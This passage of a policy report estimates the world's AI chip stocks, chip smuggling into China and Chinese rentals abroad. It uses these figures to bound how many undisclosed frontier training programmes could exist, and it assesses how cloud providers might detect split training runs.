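Smuggling into China is a likelier explanation for some of the leftover chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into the country in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that none of them came from chips credited to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, so they must be among the 3.36 million. As much as two-thirds of the unaccounted-for million could therefore be in China, where known developers want all the chips they can get.

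The true number could still exceed this ceiling. Runs of 200 days instead of 100 would double the number of possible programmes. An actor can also rent chips from one of the named companies, whose 15.7 million H100e the calculation treats as accounted for.

Errors in Nvidia's customer shares affect the remainder much more than errors in the TPU count. If Epoch AI has counted too many TPUs, it has overstated the world total and Google's holdings by the same amount, so the remainder does not change. The "Other" category makes up about a quarter of all Nvidia computing power, which implies that Nvidia's total is around 13 million H100e. If the hyperscalers' share of that were five percentage points lower than Epoch AI estimates, the remainder would grow by 670,000 H100e, enough for 39 more runs of 10^26 FLOP. An error of that size seems possible, because the 2025 shares are based on rounded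 company statements and on analysts' estimates from a year earlier.

The figures are also nearly a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, and that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the world's total stock at the end of 2025. If it does, the world will have at least 46 million H100e by the end of the year, before counting Amazon's and AMD's new chips. If the share outside named companies stays at 22%, it would be about 10 million H100e, enough for 600 runs of 10^26 FLOP. That share may have fallen, but nobody has published a similar breakdown for 2026.

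### China

China needs a separate accounting because its vendors and buyers disclose less and it makes some of its own chips. Its government might also be able to make companies pool their hardware, which nobody could do with the scattered owners in "Other". The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on verified Chinese computing systems as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the subject is generally opaque.

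Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million H100e for China covers Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips bought through official channels. It excludes smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, and chips from Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals.

#### Huawei's output

Estimates of Huawei's production vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put it at 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI's latest estimate is also 800,000 for 2025, rising to 1.5 million in 2026. Many of these chips are weak. The Ascend 950DT, one of the newest, is about half as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers. Huawei's whole output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia is likely to ship. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated 4%, deliberately using a generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips.

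Memory limits this output more than logic dies do. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Ascend logic dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But Chinese companies have only just begun to make high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026 will use a slower type of memory. Another 430,000 will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and 80,000 on newly smuggled memory. Chinese high-bandwidth memory will be enough for only 240,000.

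Those 240,000 chips, all 950DTs, come to about 120,000 H100e. If they worked as efficiently as Nvidia's, they could complete seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but not one of 10^27. Huawei's less mature software probably makes them less efficient. The memory shortage therefore limits the size of a programme that relies only on new, fully Chinese hardware. It matters less for a programme just above 10^26 FLOP, which would need about 14% of those chips.

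#### Two estimates of the national total

The newsletter ChinaTalk has estimated China's whole supply of AI computing power twice, by methods that its writers applied independently. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria adds up the chips from every source:

| Source | Median, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
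| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria's figure for Chinese-made chips includes about 200,000 H100e from companies other than Huawei, such as Alibaba and Cambricon. Epoch AI's ownership data omit these chips, which would be enough for about a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million H100e.

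In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimates China's stock of AI chips from the work they do. Corvino estimates that running AI models for users, businesses and government in China would keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100 chips busy around the clock. Assuming that installed chips are 55% utilised, this work requires 431,000. Training and research add 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in operation at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million.

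The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The 20% is a judgement based on conversations and other people's estimates, and its plausible range of 10% to 30% gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Corvino also seems to allow for idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are installed but not working. About 270,000 chips are busy at an average moment, including those used for training, and dividing that number by 20% gives 1.4 million. The two totals also measure slightly different things, since Zakaria includes a million H100e rented abroad, while Corvino's last step refers to chips that China has bought.

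A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops, or 1.59 × 10^21 operations a second, at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations. The higher number is close to Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million, which excludes rented chips, so a total between 1 and 2 million H100e inside China seems more likely than 2.8 million.

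A stock of 1.8 million H100e could supply about a hundred runs of 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes Huang's argument that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It also explains why a single national total is an incomplete measure. For example, the 1.5 million H20s that China bought are well suited to running finished models but provide only 224,000 H100e of training capacity. Corvino expects Chinese developers to reserve their best chips, such as the H800 and smuggled Blackwells, for training.

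Neither estimate can show how much of the Chinese stock belongs to secret programmes. Corvino includes five state or military-linked developers in the training estimate, but this is an assumption, and Corvino concedes that military use of AI leaves almost no public trace. An undisclosed military programme with 17,000 H100s would use about 1% of the chips in the country, far less than the uncertainty in any of these totals.

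### What customs records add

Sales and ownership data do not show which country a chip is in, but customs records can help. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched an AI Chip Imports explorer, last updated on 12 November, which combines countries' trade statistics with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If these shares also applied at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100e, slightly more than Zakaria's total without rented chips.

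The rest of the world would then have had about 18%, or 3.6 million H100e. Secret programmes with hardware outside the two leading countries could therefore have done at most about 210 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 21 of 10^27. This upper limit is as loose as the others, since American hyperscalers own many of the data centres there.

Customs codes are often too broad to isolate AI chips in trade records. Countries share an international system of six-digit codes, and some add further digits of their own. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a trade report, gives a ten-digit code for the type of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips, but uses the broader six-digit code because many countries report nothing finer. According to the World Trade Atlas, a website that maps trade statistics, its codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and personal computers. The records also show value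 rather than speed, so analysts must make assumptions about prices and chip models to convert them into H100e.

The broad trade codes make it easy to hide a secret programme's chip imports. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts world imports of processors and controllers at $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia earned $38.9 billion from AI computing hardware in almost the same twelve months. The 17,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost around $500 million, less than 0.2% of the trade under that code. Hong Kong is among the largest importers, but it re-exports much of what it receives, so an import there is weak evidence of where a chip will be used.

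Records of individual shipments are more precise, because they can list the product and the buyer. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would be roughly 115,000 to 150,000 chips. A search of company accounts alone might never have identified Megaspeed as the buyer.

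Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can also reveal discrepancies. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

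## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

American export controls have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers get around the controls mainly by diversion. A company outside China buys the chips, usually claiming it will use them itself, and then sends them on to China. An early think-tank report, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, found that this was happening to a limited extent and might grow.

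Chip smuggling did grow, but nobody can observe all of it. Analysts start from the cases that journalists and prosecutors uncover, then guess how much smuggling went undetected. The guess matters for a count of secret programmes because the last recorded owner of a smuggled chip is usually not the real one.

The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China in 2024 and 2025. The study estimates the total in two ways, first from how many chips leave legal channels and then from how many chips dealers sell inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

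### The alleged cases

Epoch AI's diversion-side estimate starts with twelve alleged cases totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) make up almost 90% of that computing power, and the other ten total about 30,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on two cases, and the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other.

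#### Supermicro

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with an American server manufacturer, widely believed to be Supermicro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of the manufacturer's servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the company posed as the final user and forwarded servers to China, and that the defendants set out dummy equipment to deceive inspectors.

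The indictment alleges that most of the company's servers went to China, but it gives a value for only some of them, at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025. If the whole $2.5 billion represents 141,000 H100e, $510 million represents about 29,000, which is still enough for one training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists the four counts, which include conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, pleaded not guilty. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.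 Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

Sun's plea is good evidence that the scheme existed. The quantities are still allegations, and they are what an estimate of smuggling needs.

#### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose imports C4ADS traced, is weaker and rests mainly on a discrepancy between two counts. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 as an alleged diversion. Some or all of them may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage somewhere Nvidia had not yet checked.

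Nvidia says the missing chips were in storage. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on this. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said its checks had found everything where it should be. In December, it said it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

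Bloomberg also found that when Nvidia told US officials how many chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, its count was 50,000 too low. Although Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips that November, according to Malaysia's trade records. If each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, like other Blackwell chips, they come to about 44,000 H100e. The records show that Megaspeed could still get chips after June, but not that the chips left Malaysia.

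The US government has not said that any of Megaspeed's chips were diverted. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal side. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) quotes the departments' joint statement of November 2026, which refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Later that month the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply it and will normally be refused one. The department cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed is or will become involved in diversion. As Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, the department did not say that any diversion had occurred.

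Nvidia denies wrongdoing, though its position on smuggling in general has changed. Jensen Huang, who stepped down as chief executive in November, answered questions from a House committee on 1 December. In his prepared statement, he said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, quotes the committee's senior Democrat as saying that by the end of the day Huang had accepted that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The Republican majority reported that Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company.

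Two days later Huang told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still believed Megaspeed had not diverted any. Huang also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspections left the impression that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look inside some of its boxes.

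The estimate should treat the 50,000 chips as possibly smuggled, even though Nvidia's inventory checks would normally be good evidence that they weren't. The Supermicro indictment describes people preparing fake servers for this kind of check.

### The detection rate

Epoch AI estimates the total from alleged cases, first reducing the figures to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, which is the share of all diverted computing power that has been discovered.

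The midpoints give a rough version of the calculation. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure is 106,000 H100e, and half of the Megaspeed figure is 56,000. Adding the 30,000 from the smaller cases gives about 191,000, and 80% of that is 153,000. At Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25%, the total is four times as large, about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

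Changing only the detection rate has a large effect:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e | Runs of 10^26 FLOP it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 90 |
| 25% | 610,000 | 36 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 15 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 11 |

The table includes both 60% and 80% because Epoch AI's study gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10 to 80% in its main text but 10 to 60% in a note. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate. The total is eight times as high at a 10% detection rate as at 80%, and this range is nearly as wide as the whole interval that Epoch AI reports for the diversion side. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about how much smuggling goes undetected.

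Little evidence supports any particular detection rate. Epoch AI bases its median partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to come to light more often than some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier shipments. This is a reasonable argument that the detection rate is higher than the share of shipments officials stop at the border, but it isn't enough to estimate how much higher.

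A single detection rate is also hard to apply when two cases dominate the list. A 25% rate would mean that for every scheme as large as the one in the Supermicro indictment, three more of that size, or many smaller ones, went undetected. Large schemes probably attract more attention than small ones, since they involve more staff, money and inspections. If investigators have already found most of the large ones, multiplying those cases by four gives too high a total.

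On the other hand, cases can take a long time to surface. Officials had held shipments to the Southeast Asian company well before the Supermicro indictment made the allegations public, and similar investigations may be under way now. If neither of the two big cases had come to light, the list would have contained only 30,000 H100e. The same discount and the same 25% detection rate would have produced a total below 100,000, even though just as many chips would have been in China. An analyst would have needed a detection rate of about 4% to reach 610,000, and would have had little reason to choose one so low.

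The division also magnifies mistakes about individual cases. The rough total of 610,000 H100e falls to 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and rises to 790,000 if all of them did. That difference of 360,000 H100e is more than three times the number in dispute.

### Counting from the dealers' side

Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise and reporters can count them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found close to 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI estimates the market by multiplying the number of vendors by the volume each sells. It takes this method, and most of its figures for 2024, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

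Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 vendors sold smuggled chips in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, give a total of 120,000 chips. Some Chinese buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 145,000.

The ranges matter more than the midpoints. Total sales would be under 8,000 chips if there were 38 vendors all at the bottom of the volume range, and 1.8 million if there were 150 all at the top. Neither extreme is plausible, since some vendors are bound to be bigger than others. But a model that drew every vendor's sales independently would greatly understate the uncertainty in the total, because high and low draws would cancel out. Epoch AI compromises by letting vendors vary individually while a shared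 factor moves the whole market up or down.

The figures for 2025 are even less certain because reporters published fewer vendor counts. Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States had stopped H20 sales and Chinese buyers were looking for alternatives. The *Financial Times* reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in those months, and that one of them accounted for almost $400 million.

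The resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years combined, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The top of the interval is so high because the estimate is the product of two numbers that could both be much larger than expected.

### Combining the two sides

Epoch AI's headline figure is a weighted average of the diversion and resale estimates. It gives more weight to diversion, where indictments provide specific quantities. Each round of the simulation draws one value from each estimate and takes their weighted average. The median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

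The blended interval is narrower than either of the originals. Its top is about 5.5 times its bottom, compared with nine times for diversion and ten for resale. It is narrower because an average is extreme only if both draws are extreme in the same direction, which is rare. If the diversion draw is 1.6 million, the top of its interval, and the resale draw is a typical 700,000, their equally weighted average is 1.15 million. Averaging also raises the median, because both distributions include a few very high values that pull up any average that includes them.

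The narrowing isn't justified, because the two sides overlap and their errors are therefore related. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear on the resale side, and the *Financial Times* figure may include servers from the Supermicro case. An error in a shared source would affect both sides, so averaging them wouldn't remove it.

An analyst who did not know which method to trust could instead pick one of the two draws at random in each round. That would leave the uncertainty almost as wide as before, at roughly 200,000 to 2 million H100e. The wider interval seems safer for estimating the number of secret programmes, because a ceiling depends on the top of the range.

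### How much the other estimates add

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model covers two smuggling routes. Shell companies buy small lots from resellers in various countries, while front companies set up as genuine cloud providers, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and send some of the chips on to China.

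CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The quantities listed implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers have reasons to exaggerate.

ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 into 2025 to get its estimate, the 452,000 H100e in Aqib Zakaria's account of China's total supply. It puts the 2025 volume at 216,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's 280,000. The gap is wider in computing power (312,000 H100e against 480,000) because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells.

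The three estimates share methods and sources, so they only weakly confirm each other, even though each median lies well inside the others' intervals. ChinaTalk built on CNAS, and Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model and many of its inputs from CNAS. All three rely on much the same newspaper investigations. If those reporters overestimated what a typical dealer sells, every estimate is too high. The most independent evidence is the Supermicro indictment, which came nine months after the CNAS report and draws on investigators' own records. If the alleged quantities are right, it supports a total in the hundreds of thousands of H100e, but we can't tell from it whether the total is 300,000 or a million.

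A better estimate would measure the missing share directly. CNAS recommends software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. Officials could then check a random sample of the chips sold in a region and see what fraction failed to respond. That fraction would be an upper limit on diversion, since some of those chips would be broken or switched off, but it would not depend on an assumed detection rate. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has deployed technology called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, but Nvidia has not published any such measurement from it.

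None of the three estimates goes beyond the end of 2025, and the incentives to smuggle have changed since then. The United States now considers licence applications for H200 sales to China, which could reduce demand for smuggled chips. In November 2026 it also restricted remote use of advanced chips in third countries, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. Some Chinese companies that used to rent computing power abroad may turn to smugglers instead. Epoch AI thinks the exposure of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the number of chips smuggled.

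### Avoiding double counting

The world total of 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025 already includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold each of them to somebody and recorded the revenue. Smuggling changes where a chip is and who controls it. Adding the 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips to the world total would count them twice and raise the resource ceiling by 38 runs of 10^26 FLOP, with no hardware to support them.

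Smuggled chips should be moved from one ownership category to another. The accounts in the last section left 1.12 million H100e with Chinese owners and 3.36 million with other owners outside the named companies. Moving 660,000 from the second group to the first gives 1.78 million in China and 2.7 million elsewhere. The Chinese stock could then supply about 105 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP instead of 66, and the rest about 159 instead of 198, but the total stays the same. Epoch AI added estimates of smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026, so anyone using a later version should check whether it already includes this transfer.

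The same mistake is possible with national totals. Zakaria's figure of 2.8 million H100e for China includes smuggled chips. Adding it to Epoch AI's remainder for the rest of the world would count those chips twice, once in China and once in the countries they were smuggled from.

### From smuggled chips to secret programmes

If the smuggled chips all sat in clusters just big enough for a 100-day run (17,000 H100e for 10^26 FLOP or 170,000 for 10^27), Epoch AI's estimates would translate as follows:

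| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | Clusters for 10^26 FLOP | Clusters for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e (low end) | 17 | 1 |
| 660,000 H100e (median) | 38 | 3 |
| 1.6 million H100e (high end) | 94 | 9 |

If each programme needs two to three times as many chips to allow for experiments, the median volume of smuggled chips is enough for 13 to 19 programmes at 10^26 FLOP and only one at 10^27 FLOP.

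Reports about the buyers suggest that far fewer such clusters exist. Dealers told reporters that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Epoch AI lists some larger orders, including one for about 2,000 chips and one for 2,400 H100s placed by a maker of electrical appliances. To assemble 17,000 H100s, an actor would need about seven orders of 2,400 chips, or about 70 of the typical size.

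Each extra order is another chance for someone to notice. The order for 2,400 was big enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. If every order of that size had an independent 25% chance of being discovered, there would be an 87% chance of at least one of the seven being discovered. That would not necessarily expose the programme, though, because the buyer could be a shell company and the other six orders could remain hidden.

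Plans for Chinese data centres also look fairly scattered. Quartz reported that Chinese firms intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at about three dozen sites, an average of about 3,200 per site. If the chips are H100s, that is less than a fifth of what a 10^26 run needs, although one site could have far more than the average.

In 2024 C4ADS searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese entities that were buying restricted Nvidia chips. Several were already on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, and others were large universities. These organisations would be natural candidates for a secret programme, but buying chips through public tenders does little to hide the purchases, and owning some restricted chips doesn't mean they have anywhere near 17,000.

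The evidence on small orders has a serious gap because it comes from dealers who were willing to talk. Most of the computing power in the alleged cases moved through two much larger channels, and the final customers of the Supermicro scheme are not publicly known. Servers worth $510 million went to China within weeks, according to the indictment. If they all went to one customer, that single batch of shipments could have provided enough computing power for a 10^26 run. A state agency or a big company would also be more likely to use such a channel than to collect chips from 70 small dealers.

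Even then, the buyer might be an already known developer. Chinese AI companies are short of good training chips and have the staff to use them, so they are probably the most eager buyers of large shipments. Chips smuggled to such a company would give a known actor hidden capacity, but would not increase the number of actors.

As an illustration, if a tenth of the median volume went to organisations that nobody associates with frontier training, and they pooled it efficiently, they would have 66,000 H100e. That is enough for one or two programmes at 10^26 FLOP, including experiments, and none at 10^27. Nobody has measured the real share, which could be close to zero. Ten programmes at 10^26 FLOP would require at least half of all the smuggled chips.

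These figures apply only to China. An actor in a country that can buy Nvidia's chips legally doesn't need to smuggle them, and its hardware would be among the 2.7 million H100e elsewhere.

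## Checking for rented computing power

Counting chips by owner misses any actor that rents them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If a secret programme rented its computing power, the chips it used would be among the 15.7 million H100e that the ownership count treats as accounted for.

An actor that rents computing power doesn't need to import chips, construct a building or find a power supply. But the cloud provider knows who the customer is, what it pays and how heavily it uses the machines.

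### Who uses the world's chips

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power the five largest frontier developers used in December 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
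| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The figure for OpenAI comes from the power capacity the company has disclosed. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders have to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and everything else.

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. Vendors had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it is two quarters, only 12 million were running and they used 51%. Epoch AI's finding that the five probably used less than half of the world's supply therefore holds unless installation takes about two quarters or longer.

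Everyone else was therefore using between 6 and 10 million H100e, mostly for ordinary business. Google says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and sells Google's own models. By outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its chips in mid-2025 to choose which posts and advertisements to show. A programme with 17,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, would account for at most 0.3% of the 6 to 10 million, so totals like this could not reveal it.

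*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 can be rented. If that includes the 2.9 million that OpenAI and Anthropic use, about 6 million are left for other customers. Those could supply at most 350 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, or 35 of 10^27. This ceiling and the one for chips outside the named companies both include smaller cloud companies' chips, so adding them would count those chips twice.

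A newcomer would struggle to rent a large block of chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen about 30% during the year, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were taking so much of the supply.

### What a provider can see

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 41 million H100-hours. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or roughly $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent. At that price the run would cost about $80 million. It would occupy 2% of the chips that CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025, and the customer running it could easily be a small provider's largest. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that providers already know from ordinary billing how much computing each customer uses.

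*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what providers can record without reading a customer's code or data. Customers must say in advance how many machines they want, of what type and for how long. To keep the equipment working, providers also measure power use, traffic between machines, and the data entering and leaving the cluster. Some track how busy each chip and its memory are. For billing and security, providers keep names, addresses, payment details and the internet addresses from which customers log in.

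A large training run has a recognisable pattern in these records. The chips exchange results after almost every step, so traffic inside the cluster is very heavy, while traffic with the outside world is normally close to zero. A cluster that serves a finished model to the public constantly exchanges requests and answers over the internet. Big scientific simulations are harder to tell apart from training because they can also keep many connected machines busy for weeks.

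Cloud providers have the technical means to monitor what customers run, but they generally say they do not, partly to protect privacy (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). A provider may therefore know that a customer has rented 17,000 chips for three months without knowing that the customer is training a frontier model.

### Detecting a divided run

A customer who wanted to stay below a reporting threshold might split a training run among several accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transfers to avoid reports. They consider runs split into consecutive or simultaneous jobs, and training disguised as something else.

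One proposed method first sorts individual jobs by total operations, operations per second and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, the suggested threshold for total operations is 10^24, which is low enough to catch the parts of a training run split into several jobs.

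The second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that follow one another, and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. An inspector then looks at any customer whose combined total or speed is too high. Anyone staying under the speed limit would need at least three years to train a frontier model, by which time the model would be out of date. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, the limit is about 1,500 H100s.

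Seferis and Fist conclude that this method would probably work. Splitting a training run into consecutive jobs or disguising it with extra activity does not reduce the computation it needs. Jobs that run at the same time have to exchange updates. Researchers have cut this traffic about 500-fold in small experiments, but training a frontier model would still produce large, regular transfers. The method fails only if the separate jobs can train with almost no communication. The experiments Seferis and Fist cite used four servers of eight chips each, so they are weak evidence about what is possible with thousands of chips.

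The argument is convincing about detecting the computation but less convincing about identifying the customer. The second step works only if the provider knows which accounts belong together, and Tan points out that shell companies can hide who owns an account. Providers would also have to verify their customers and share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator. Seferis and Fist say this only partly happens today. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run. That may be true at 10^27 FLOP, but there are dozens of smaller cloud companies, and 17,000 H100s is no longer a huge cluster.

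Nobody has tried the method on real frontier workloads, and it could produce many more false alarms than its designers expect. A job of 10^24 operations needs only about 170 H100s for 100 days, so the first step would flag many ordinary customers. The paper gives reason to think that providers could detect secret training with high probability, but an analyst should not assume that they already do.

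### Chinese companies abroad

Chinese companies are the best-documented renters of foreign computing power. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. Each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so together they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 45 days.

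All three companies are well-known developers. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, is more relevant to this count. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Tan considers these enough to adapt a frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That underestimates them if the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The chips are equivalent to about 5,800 H100s, a third of the number needed to finish a run of that size in 100 days, so they could finish it in under ten months. A 10^27 FLOP run would take them eight years.

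ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million H100e for all Chinese rentals abroad comes from a simulation. It assigns a range of sizes to each known project, then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. Among the known projects, ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, is the largest source of uncertainty. The multiplier, like the detection rate for smuggling, is a guess about what is missing. Aqib Zakaria, who made the estimate, asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. Zakaria thinks access through smaller cloud companies is the least understood.

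Zakaria also doubts that Chinese firms can use the rented chips for large-scale training, arguing that signals take too long to travel between China and the data centres. A reader objected that this delay should not matter much for training. The objection seems right, because the chips in a training run mostly need fast links to one another, and Alibaba and ByteDance are reportedly already training abroad.

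Less is known about Chinese firms renting computing power in the United States. Tan thinks some probably do, but that most prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

### Who must identify customers

Until recently, US export controls did not cover cloud rentals. The law firm Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took this position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips it could not buy.

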